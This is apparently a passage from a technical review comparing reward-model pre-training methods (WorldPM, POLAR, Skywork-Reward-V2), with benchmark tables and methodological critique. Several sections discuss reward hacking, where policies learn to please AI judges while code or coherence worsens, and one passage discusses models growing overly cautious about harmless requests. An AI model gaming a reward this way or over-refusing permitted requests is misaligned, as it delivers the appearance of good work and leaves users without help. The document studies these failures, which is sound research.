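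The safety results are mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be related to WorldPM's growing caution about harmless requests that sound dangerous. RM-Bench measures this directly with 157 such requests. The part labeled "Response" appears to cover them, since its published percentages are consistent with 157 questions. On these questions, the pre-trained models do better in four of the six comparisons, equally well in one and worse in one, so any caution they learned from the votes doesn't seem to have survived fine-tuning.

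The choice of curated set has a much larger effect on RMB's harmlessness test. Without votes, the 72B model scores 69.4% after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 and 60.5% after fine-tuning on RLHFlow, although the linked RLHFlow dataset's name indicates that it includes safety data. Votes change these results by less than a point in either direction.

### Does a longer first stage still help?

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the 72B model on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, starting from checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million. After that, average accuracy on PPE's objective tests improved the most consistently. The subjective results fluctuated a good deal, although they say more pre-training generally improved them.

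If each doubling of the data added the same amount, we would expect most of the gain to come early. The first training step used about 10,000 pairs, and reaching 15 million takes about 10.6 doublings. Nine of them come before 5 million, so about 85% of the gain should have appeared by then. For the model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, votes add 5.3 points in total to the average of PPE's five objective tests. Only about 0.8 of those points would come from the last 10 million pairs, a difference that is hard to detect without repeated runs.

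A benefit that levels off at a fixed maximum could look much the same. The researchers relate the result to scaling laws, but they don't fit one to the fine-tuned models, and three checkpoints from one run couldn't support such a fit. Testing versions saved after 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 million pairs would take little work and would show how the gain grows with the number of pairs. If a few hundred thousand pairs produced most of the gain, developers could skip most of the first stage.

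### POLAR without its first stage

Dou and colleagues ran a similar comparison for POLAR. They fine-tuned InternLM2.5 language models on the same 150,000 human-ranked examples, but without the authorship training first. They also trained ordinary preference models on these rankings, without reference answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model correctly chose the second-best answer over the third-best.

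| Training | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship labels, then human rankings, with references | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Human rankings only, with references | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Human rankings only, without references | 63.3 | 70.8 |

Authorship training adds 1.4 points at 1.8B but doesn't help at 7B, where the model without it scores 0.2 points higher. References add much more, 9.3 points at 1.8B and 5.7 at 7B, even without authorship training. Most of POLAR's advantage over an ordinary preference model on this test therefore comes from comparing each candidate with a good answer.

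Judging by this test, the model seems to learn much the same thing from both stages at 1.8B. It scores 66.3% after authorship training alone, 72.6% after training on human rankings alone, and 74.0% after both. If the two gains over guessing added up, the combination would reach 88.9%.

The average could obscure gains in some categories, since more than half of the questions appear to be about harmlessness, where authorship training changes accuracy by less than a point. Authorship training improves accuracy on chat, STEM, coding and question answering at both model sizes. At 7B, the largest of these gains is 7.3 points, on chat, but accuracy on brainstorming falls by 7.6 points. If we estimate the size of each category from its percentages, the net gain outside harmlessness is about 3.6 points at 1.8B (about 33 of 920 questions) and 0.7 points at 7B (about 6 questions).

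The effect of model size thus differs between the two projects. With the smaller curated sets, WorldPM's objective gains are larger at 72B than at 7B, whereas POLAR's gain at 1.8B almost disappears at 7B. One possible reason for POLAR's result is that the 7B language model could already detect the similarities that matter, so human rankings were enough to teach it which ones to use. This is a guess, because POLAR reports only two model sizes and no repeated accuracy runs.

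Dou and colleagues accept that the models without authorship training are competitive on accuracy. But they argue that accuracy tests miss much of what a preference model needs for reinforcement learning, and they rely more on evaluating the policies trained with the models.

### 26 million curated pairs

The largest curated set in the WorldPM experiments is small compared with the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy* (ICLR 2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public comparisons from more than 40 sources and used 26 million of them to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss and did no preference pre-training on forum votes or authorship labels.

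The team built the set in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked some comparisons under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled many more comparisons, guided by similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a preference model on the AI labels, tested it on the human labels and looked for new comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong.

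The number of new comparisons depended on p, the probability the model gave the human-chosen answer. If p was 0.5 or less, the team retrieved the eight most similar comparisons. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.95. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

The second stage supplied the other 25 million or so without any human checking. Its pool excluded every pair that people had originally labelled. Selection relied on two preference models, one from the first stage and one trained only on human-checked data, and the first model's confidence determined which pairs needed no new label. Wang and colleagues rejected a similar filter for forum votes because it passes on the filtering model's own standards. Most of these "curated" labels are therefore cheap, like weak labels, but the selection process is meant to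 extend a smaller number of careful human judgements.

PPE allows a rough comparison with WorldPM. The scores below are without style control, and the correctness scores average PPE's five objective tests.

| Model | Curated pairs | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no votes | 800,000 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| WorldPM-7B | 800,000 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no votes | 800,000 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
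| WorldPM-72B | 800,000 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 26 million | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 26 million | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 26 million | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 26 million | 70.6 | 75.1 |

The 8B Skywork model agrees with Chatbot Arena users more often than the fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Even the 0.6B Skywork model roughly matches WorldPM-7B. Both teams also tested an existing preference model, ArmoRM, which helps show how far their procedures differ. On human preference, Wang and colleagues report 60.2% for ArmoRM and Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 60.6%, so the two teams' scores seem comparable. On correctness, the figures are 64.3% and 60.6%, so WorldPM's scores may be a few points higher than they would be under the Skywork procedure, partly because Wang and colleagues removed some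 of the coding questions.

These Skywork models also started from Qwen3, a newer family than Qwen2.5. Their 40 public sources may include published Chatbot Arena votes, which would help on a test built from such votes. The comparison shows that a small model can reach this accuracy without forum votes, but the 26 million pairs may not be the only reason it does.

It also doesn't show whether forum votes would still help a model that then trains on 26 million curated pairs. WorldPM's 72B results suggest that the gain would be very small, but the 7B results are more encouraging because the gains were nearly constant on seven of the eight objective tests. Fine-tuning both WorldPM-7B and the plain Qwen2.5-7B on the Skywork data would test this directly.

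### Tests by other researchers

Qwen states on its model page that starting from WorldPM gives better performance than training from scratch. The pre-trained model was more accurate in 85 of 108 comparisons, but these are the developers' own results. The main results in Skywork-Reward-V2 include RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, where the 8B Qwen3 version scores 78.2%. They also cover eight earlier public preference models, but not WorldPM or POLAR.

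Dou and colleagues tested the version of WorldPM-72B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. They report that POLAR-7B beat it by 5.8 points on average, which puts WorldPM at about 70.5%. Skywork-Reward-27B, an older model trained on 80,000 curated pairs without a large first training stage, scored 72.4% in the same study. The large share of harmlessness questions probably lowered WorldPM's score, because this version had scored only 67.9% on RMB's harmlessness part when its own team tested it without style control.

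This test isn't fully independent, since the two papers share three authors. It doesn't include a 72B model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback but not trained on votes, so it can't measure what the votes contributed. POLAR also had the best answer as a reference.

There are few signs so far that other developers use WorldPM as a starting point. The Hugging Face page for Wang and colleagues' models has shown 75 downloads for the version without fine-tuning, compared with 470 for the HelpSteer2 version and 762 for the UltraFeedback version. The team released the models only at 72B, a size that few groups can afford to fine-tune, so the low count may reflect the cost of fine-tuning more than the method's value. Releasing the 7B model would let many more researchers repeat the comparison on their own curated data.

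## Do the resulting models train better assistants?

Developers build preference models to improve a policy, and accuracy on fixed pairs of answers measures that only indirectly. So Wang and colleagues also tested theirs in best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning, and Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train four policies. In most of these tests, answers improved more when the preference model had first trained on weak labels. But much of the improvement was measured on benchmarks where an AI model judges the answers.

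### Why accuracy can mislead

An error that is rare among test pairs can be common among the answers a preference model selects. Suppose a model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives a very high score to any answer with a certain quirk. If one answer in a hundred has the quirk, only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model is at least 98% accurate. But in best-of-64 sampling, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 answers has the quirk, and the system will then output an answer with the quirk. With 256 answers, the chance is 92%. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy to produce the quirk more often.

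*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the statistics behind the method, points out that any preference model has to be reliable on the answers that optimisation leads to, which may be unlike anything in the labelled data.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a version of the true reward that kept the order of the answers but shrank the gaps between their scores. This reward was perfectly accurate, but it trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy less well than some less accurate preference models did.

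The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain this. In the earlier example with three answers, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 raised the probability of the best answer from 0.2 to 0.529. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 rank the answers in the same order but raise that probability only to 0.227. GRPO, the algorithm used in WorldPM's reinforcement-learning test, is less sensitive to this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels out any shrinking of the gaps by a common factor.

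### Choosing one answer out of 64

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned preference models on the three curated sets, with and without earlier training on votes, and used them to choose answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt for the 7B preference models, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the same for the 72B models. An AI judge then evaluated the top-scoring answers. The table shows how many points the training on votes added.

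| Test | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Arena Hard, style-controlled | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 2.6 | 0.2 | −2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −1.4 |

The votes helped in 22 of the 24 comparisons, but the comparisons are not all independent, because the controlled rows rescore the same answers as the rows above them. Both exceptions involve RLHFlow, the largest curated set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the votes add less to RLHFlow because it is already large and high-quality, which fits the pattern in their accuracy results.

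The choice of curated set again matters about as much as the votes. On Arena Hard, the 7B model trained only on RLHFlow scores 72.4, higher than the model trained on votes and HelpSteer2 (70.3) and about the same as the one trained on votes and UltraFeedback (72.1).

### WorldPM in reinforcement learning

For their reinforcement-learning test, Wang and colleagues trained two 72B preference models on Qwen's in-house comparisons, starting one from WorldPM. They then used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with GRPO.

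| Test | Source of the test | Without votes | With votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | In-house | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.31 |
| Code | In-house | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.88 |
| Open questions | In-house | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.10 |
| Creative writing | In-house | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.55 |
| Instruction following | In-house | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.03 |
| Arena Hard | Public | 91.06 | 93.13 | 2.07 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | Public | 8.56 | 8.62 | 0.06 |
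| AlpacaEval | Public | 90.90 | 91.04 | 0.14 |

All eight results improve, but the largest gains are on tests that only Qwen can run. The paper's abstract gives in-house gains of 4% to 8%, a range that fits code, creative writing and instruction following but not the other two in-house results. Qwen based the in-house tests on Arena Hard's method, so an AI judge probably scores even the maths and code. Qwen also collected the preference data, so the data and the tests may well favour the same qualities.

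High starting scores left little room for improvement on the public tests. That doesn't fully explain the tiny gain on AlpacaEval, since Arena Hard started at almost the same level and rose by 2 points. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers and to correct mistakes, which suits WorldPM better.

The paper doesn't give QwQ-32B's scores before training, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning helped overall. It also reports only one result for each preference model, which leaves unclear how much the difference would vary between runs. The paper doesn't give the size of the in-house preference set either, which matters because the votes helped least with the largest public set.

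Wang and colleagues expect preference models to play a limited role in future training, because programs can check maths and code, retrieval can help check facts, and a model can compare an answer with a reference where one exists. They consider preference models indispensable mainly for subjective tasks, where they expect better annotation to help more than a larger pre-training stage. Their results only partly fit this view. Creative writing, which no program can check, gained 4.6 points, but the largest gain was in code and the smallest in-house gain was on open questions.

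### POLAR on four policies

Dou and colleagues trained their policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. It then makes answers that score above the prediction more likely, and limits each update so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. Runs took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs for the smaller policies and about 72 hours on 64 GPUs for the largest. The team averaged its results over several random seeds but didn't report how much the results varied between seeds.

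POLAR scored each answer by comparing it with a reference from a stronger model. The table gives each policy's average over 20 public benchmarks. The WorldPM column refers to the 72B version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

| Policy | Before training | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 58.34 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.44 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
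| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 57.84 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 66.64 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B gives the best average for every policy, and WorldPM is always the best of the five other preference models. The conference slides *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) highlight the results for Llama, the most favourable case for POLAR, where POLAR-7B gains 9.0 points over the untrained policy and 6.7 over WorldPM. Its lead over WorldPM is between 2.1 and 3.3 points for the other three policies.

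Much of the apparent benefit of a larger POLAR model also comes from Llama. Going from 1.8B to 7B adds 3.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 0.6 for each of the other two policies. Dou and colleagues describe the 7B model's advantage as significant and contrast it with the two POLAR models' similar accuracy on preference pairs. The contrast is clear only for some policies, and because they don't report variation between seeds, a gap of 0.6 could be chance.

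Three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena Hard and WildBench, account for 59% of Llama's total gain with POLAR-7B. Its AlpacaEval score alone rises from 23.7 to 72.3. AI models judge the answers on all three benchmarks. POLAR rewarded the policy for answers that resembled its references, which came from strong AI models, and an AI judge may rate such answers higher than people would. The paper also doesn't report answer length, which can strongly affect AlpacaEval scores.

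POLAR-7B also improved Llama's scores on some benchmarks with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 83.4% to 88.4%. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it rose from 46.9% to 67.8%, though a gain that large may partly come from following the required answer format better. Llama's score on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, fell from 60.7% to 50.7%.

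The other preference models more often improved chat while weakening other skills. After training with InternLM2-Reward-20B, Llama's AlpacaEval score more than doubled to 51.7, but its accuracy on the coding test HumanEval fell from 71.3% to 59.2%. This could be reward hacking, with the policy learning to write answers that a judge scores highly while its code gets worse.

Dou and colleagues sort the 20 benchmarks into six groups, which gives 24 group averages across the four policies. Training with POLAR-7B improved all 24 averages, compared with 20 for WorldPM, 14 for Skywork-Reward-27B and 8 for InternLM2-Reward-20B. This consistency is stronger evidence for POLAR than the size of its gain on any one chat test.

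### Pre-training, references or human rankings?

To find out what POLAR's authorship training contributed, Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B with simpler versions of the preference model. All versions used the same 150,000 human rankings.

| Preference model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings, without references | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings, with references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
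| Authorship labels, then human rankings, with references | 62.60 | 63.18 |

With the 1.8B preference model, human rankings add 1.1 points, references another 1.9 and authorship training another 3.2. With the 7B model, the gains are 3.2, 1.0 and 2.4 points. Authorship training therefore contributes most at the smaller size, and human rankings contribute most at the larger.

On preference pairs, by contrast, references had improved accuracy far more than authorship training had, which didn't help the 7B model at all. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that this model didn't need its costly pre-training.

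In the ablation, the 7B model with references but without authorship training scores 60.76, about the same as WorldPM's 60.49. Nearly all of POLAR-7B's 2.7-point lead over WorldPM on this policy therefore depends on authorship training.

AlpacaEval, Arena Hard and WildBench again account for most of the benefit of authorship training, 56% at 1.8B and 64% at 7B. At 7B, another 18% comes from FoFo, which tests whether answers follow a prescribed format. Scores on the other 16 benchmarks rise by only about half a point on average. Authorship training seems mainly to help the policy follow formatting rules and write answers that AI judges prefer, with little effect on its knowledge or reasoning.

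One explanation is that authorship training makes the preference model better at comparing answers by the same policy, an ability that ordinary test pairs hardly measure. Another is that the training changes the gaps between scores but not how the answers rank. Measuring how widely each version's scores vary on InternLM3-8B's own answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of fine-tuning settings may have exaggerated the benefit somewhat. Dou and colleagues tried several configurations for POLAR, picked the best one that avoided over-optimisation, and reused it for the simpler versions. Those versions started from different weights, so other settings might have suited them better.

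### Training on the references directly

A developer who already has 1.25 million good answers could skip the preference model and train the policy to reproduce those answers (supervised fine-tuning). Dou and colleagues tried this on three policies with the same prompts and references.

| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
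| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning left two of the averages almost unchanged and raised the third by 1.3 points, so access to the references can't by itself explain POLAR's results. Fine-tuning did teach the policies some of what AI judges reward. Qwen2.5-32B's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.3 to 75.5, close to the 78.9 it reached with POLAR. But its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.6% on HumanEval, and from 83.4% to 80.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

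Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to copy other models' wording token by token, even where its own approach would have worked. PPO instead trains the policy on scores for its own answers, and the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Either difference could explain why POLAR did less damage.

Another useful control would be to run PPO with a simpler reward, the embedding similarity between a response and the same references. OpenAI's text embeddings predicted preferences about as well as POLAR-1.8B did before fine-tuning, but Dou and colleagues tested the embeddings only on pairs. If PPO with this reward came close to POLAR's results, most of the benefit would come from rewarding resemblance to a good answer, however it is measured.

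### Is the comparison with other preference models fair?

POLAR has information that the other preference models lack, because it compares each answer with a reference answer from a stronger model. To compensate, Dou and colleagues also ran PPO with the reference in the other models' prompts and reported whichever setting worked better, which was consistently the one without references. The other models weren't trained to use a reference, so this is a reasonable test of them as released, but it doesn't show how well they would do with that training.

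The results don't show whether authorship labels are better than forum votes, because WorldPM and POLAR differed in starting language model, curated data and size. Dou and colleagues also chose the UltraFeedback version of WorldPM. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 tests, the 72B version fine-tuned on RLHFlow scored higher than the UltraFeedback version on both Arena Hard measures and on AlpacaEval, but clearly lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval. To compare the labels, researchers would need to pre-train copies of one language model on each kind of label, then fine-tune both the same way, with references.

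The scale of the scores could also have affected the results. POLAR-7B's scores for the "strawberry" answers span more than 11 points, whereas WorldPM-72B's scores for the good and bad answers about sleep differ by only 2.27. These are just illustrations, but under a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by five has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the penalty to a fifth. Dou and colleagues mostly used their training software's standard settings for all the preference models, and they don't describe any rescaling of the scores. Comparing policies that had moved equally far from the starting model would remove any advantage from larger scores.

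The paper's headline accuracy figures also make POLAR's lead look larger than it is overall. According to the abstract, POLAR-7B raises accuracy from 54.8% to 81.0% on STEM and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. The published percentages suggest that these categories have only 84 and 76 questions, out of more than 2,000. Some baselines also scored higher in these categories when they had a reference. Their best scores in the appendix are 60.7% on STEM and 60.5% on creative writing. Compared with those scores, POLAR-7B's lead falls from 26.2 to 20.3 points on STEM and from 27.6 to 25.0 points on creative writing.

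POLAR-1.8B leads Skywork-Reward-27B by only 1.6 points on average across all the questions (74.0% to 72.4%), partly because Skywork is slightly ahead on harmlessness, the largest category. Weighting every category equally would widen POLAR's lead (74.8% to 66.5%), but it would also give a handful of reasoning questions as much influence as hundreds about harmlessness.

The paper's comparison of labelling costs lists 40 million samples for Skywork-Reward-8B, but the correct figure is 80,000. The larger figure may come from the data pool used for the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Dou and colleagues didn't test.

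### Reward hacking in later use

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a companion chatbot for emotional conversation. When the developers used WorldPM as the reward, reward hacking appeared after about 3,000 training samples, and adding reference answers delayed it only to about 4,000. Emotional conversation is far removed from StackExchange, which makes this a demanding test, but it is also the kind of subjective task for which Wang and colleagues consider preference models indispensable.

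In Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model to tell whether a person or a language model had written a reply, a label much like POLAR's. When the model saw replies without the surrounding conversation, it learned surface style, and the policy began to produce human-sounding replies that made no sense in context. To correct this, the team added whole conversations to the training data. In some, they replaced the user's last message with one from another conversation, so that the model had to check whether the reply fitted. POLAR always sees the prompt, which should reduce this risk, but authorship labels can still reward any recognisable habit, whether or not it improves the answer.

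POLAR's own laboratory has continued to use it. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write peer reviews of scientific papers and authors' replies to those reviews. The reward included POLAR's score, along with checks on the structure of the text and on whether the agent had retrieved the papers it cited. The POLAR score rose steadily during training, but it would also rise if the agents were exploiting POLAR's weaknesses, so this isn't evidence of better reviews. The study shares two authors with the POLAR paper and isn't an independent replication.

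Neither project isolates the effect of the weak labels. To do so, researchers could train two copies of the same policy, one with a preference model that went through the weak-label stage and one with a preference model that skipped it, and continue well past the usual stopping point. Human ratings of both policies' answers at regular intervals would show whether the weak labels delay reward hacking.
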